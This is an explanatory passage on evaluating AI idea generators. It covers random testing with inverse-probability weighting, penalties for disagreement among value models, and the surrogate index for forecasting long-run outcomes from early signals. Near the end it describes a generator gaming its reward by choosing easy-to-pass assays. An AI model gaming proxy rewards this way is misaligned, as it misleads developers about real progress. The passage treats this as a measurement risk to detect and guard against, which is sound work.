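Laboratories tend to test the ideas with the highest scores. This corrects overestimates, because overrated ideas soon get tested and fail, but underestimates can last forever. Suppose a value model gives a class of ideas a 2 percent chance of success when the true rate is 20 percent, and the laboratory tests only ideas rated above 10 percent. The laboratory never tests this class, so it gets no results that could correct the estimate. The generator also learns to stop proposing such ideas, so eventually nobody has the chance to notice the mistake.

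The simplest remedy is to test some ideas at random. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas and tests all 100 with high scores, of which 20 succeed. It also tests 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and 9 succeed. The success rate among the tested ideas is 29 out of 190, or 15 percent, which is too high for the whole list because most of the low-scoring ideas were not tested. To correct this, the laboratory divides each result by the idea's chance of being tested, so each high-scoring success counts once and each low-scoring success counts ten times. This gives an estimated 20 + 90 = 110 good ideas, or 11 percent of the list, most of them with low scores.

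Random testing costs money, since each success among the low-scoring ideas took ten tests on average, compared with five among the others. Weighting also magnifies the effect of luck. The laboratory could easily have had 6 or 12 successes instead of 9, which would change the estimate for the low-scoring ideas from 90 to 60 or 120. If it had tested only 9 low-scoring ideas, a single lucky success would have counted as 100. Weighting also cannot correct for ideas that had no chance of being tested.

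When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals instead of top-rated ones, the average improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. Testing top-rated proposals is the better way to catch overestimates before training reinforces them. But this is limited evidence against random testing, because the random tests drew on the generator's current proposals and so couldn't reveal good ideas it had stopped proposing. Adding 100 random records at the start and never updating them gave an average improvement of 0.015, better than random testing during training. This is harder to explain, but perhaps the variety of the original records helped, or perhaps differences of this size are partly chance.

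A developer can also train several value models and lower the scores of ideas on which their estimates differ. Suppose five models give idea A chances between 28 and 32 percent, averaging 30, and give idea B chances of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent, averaging 36. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves A at about 28 percent and B at 12. The generator then gets less reward for ideas that only one or two of the models overrate.

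However, models with the same training data tend to make the same mistakes, which their agreement hides. If each model's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the others' errors, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.68, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.6. The discount also lowers rewards most for unusual ideas, because the models have the least evidence about them. A reasonable compromise is to reduce the generator's reward when the models disagree but to favor ideas they disagree on when choosing what to test, since those tests correct the value models most.

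### Combining early signals into one forecast

Most projects produce some evidence long before their final outcome is known, such as a pilot result, an independent replication or early interest from other laboratories. Economists have a method for combining such signals, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed in *The Surrogate Index* for policies whose main effects take years to appear. For example, smaller school classes may affect pupils' earnings as adults.

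The method needs two sets of data. In research, the first would be old projects with known early signals S and final outcomes Y. The second would be new projects from two generators, with early signals but no outcomes yet. The surrogate index is the average outcome of old projects that had the same early signals s and the same background x, such as the field:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

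The estimated long-run benefit of the new generator over the old one is

$$\tau = E\!\left[\mu(S, X)\left(\frac{W}{\rho(X)} - \frac{1 - W}{1 - \rho(X)}\right)\right]$$

where W is 1 for an idea from the new generator and 0 for one from the old, and ρ(X) is the chance that a project with background X got its idea from the new generator. This is the same weighting as for tested and untested ideas. If a coin toss decides which generator works on each problem, the formula comes down to comparing the average index of the two groups.

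Suppose that, among old projects, a promising pilot added 15 percentage points to the chance of a validated result and an independent replication added 25. If the new generator raises the share of promising pilots from 30 to 40 percent and the share of replications from 10 to 14 percent, the estimated benefit is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment and earnings predict later employment. Six quarters of early data were enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years fairly closely. The standard errors were 35 percent smaller than with the real long-term results, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants, because the predicted outcomes leave out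 the chance events that affect people in later years.

The crucial assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know a project's early signals and background, knowing which generator proposed it does not help us predict the outcome any better. In the example, if the new generator gets more promising pilots only by choosing assays that are easy to pass, the 1.5 points from pilots do not reflect a real improvement in outcomes. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A seed idea may show no early signal at all, so the index would undervalue a generator that produces many of them.

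The method also assumes that early signals predict final outcomes in the same way in both sets of data. Old projects mostly tested human ideas, and a promising pilot may be weaker evidence for an idea from a language model. These data can't confirm either surrogacy or this assumption, because no new project has a final outcome yet. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies, and drug development has enough old records to start one.

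An index that works for comparing generators may stop working once it becomes their reward. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Adding time spent on the website makes the forecast less vulnerable to clickbait. A developer could also leave one early signal, such as independent replication, out of the generator's reward. If pilot results kept improving during training but replication results did not, the generator would probably be learning to pass pilots rather than to propose ideas that replicate.
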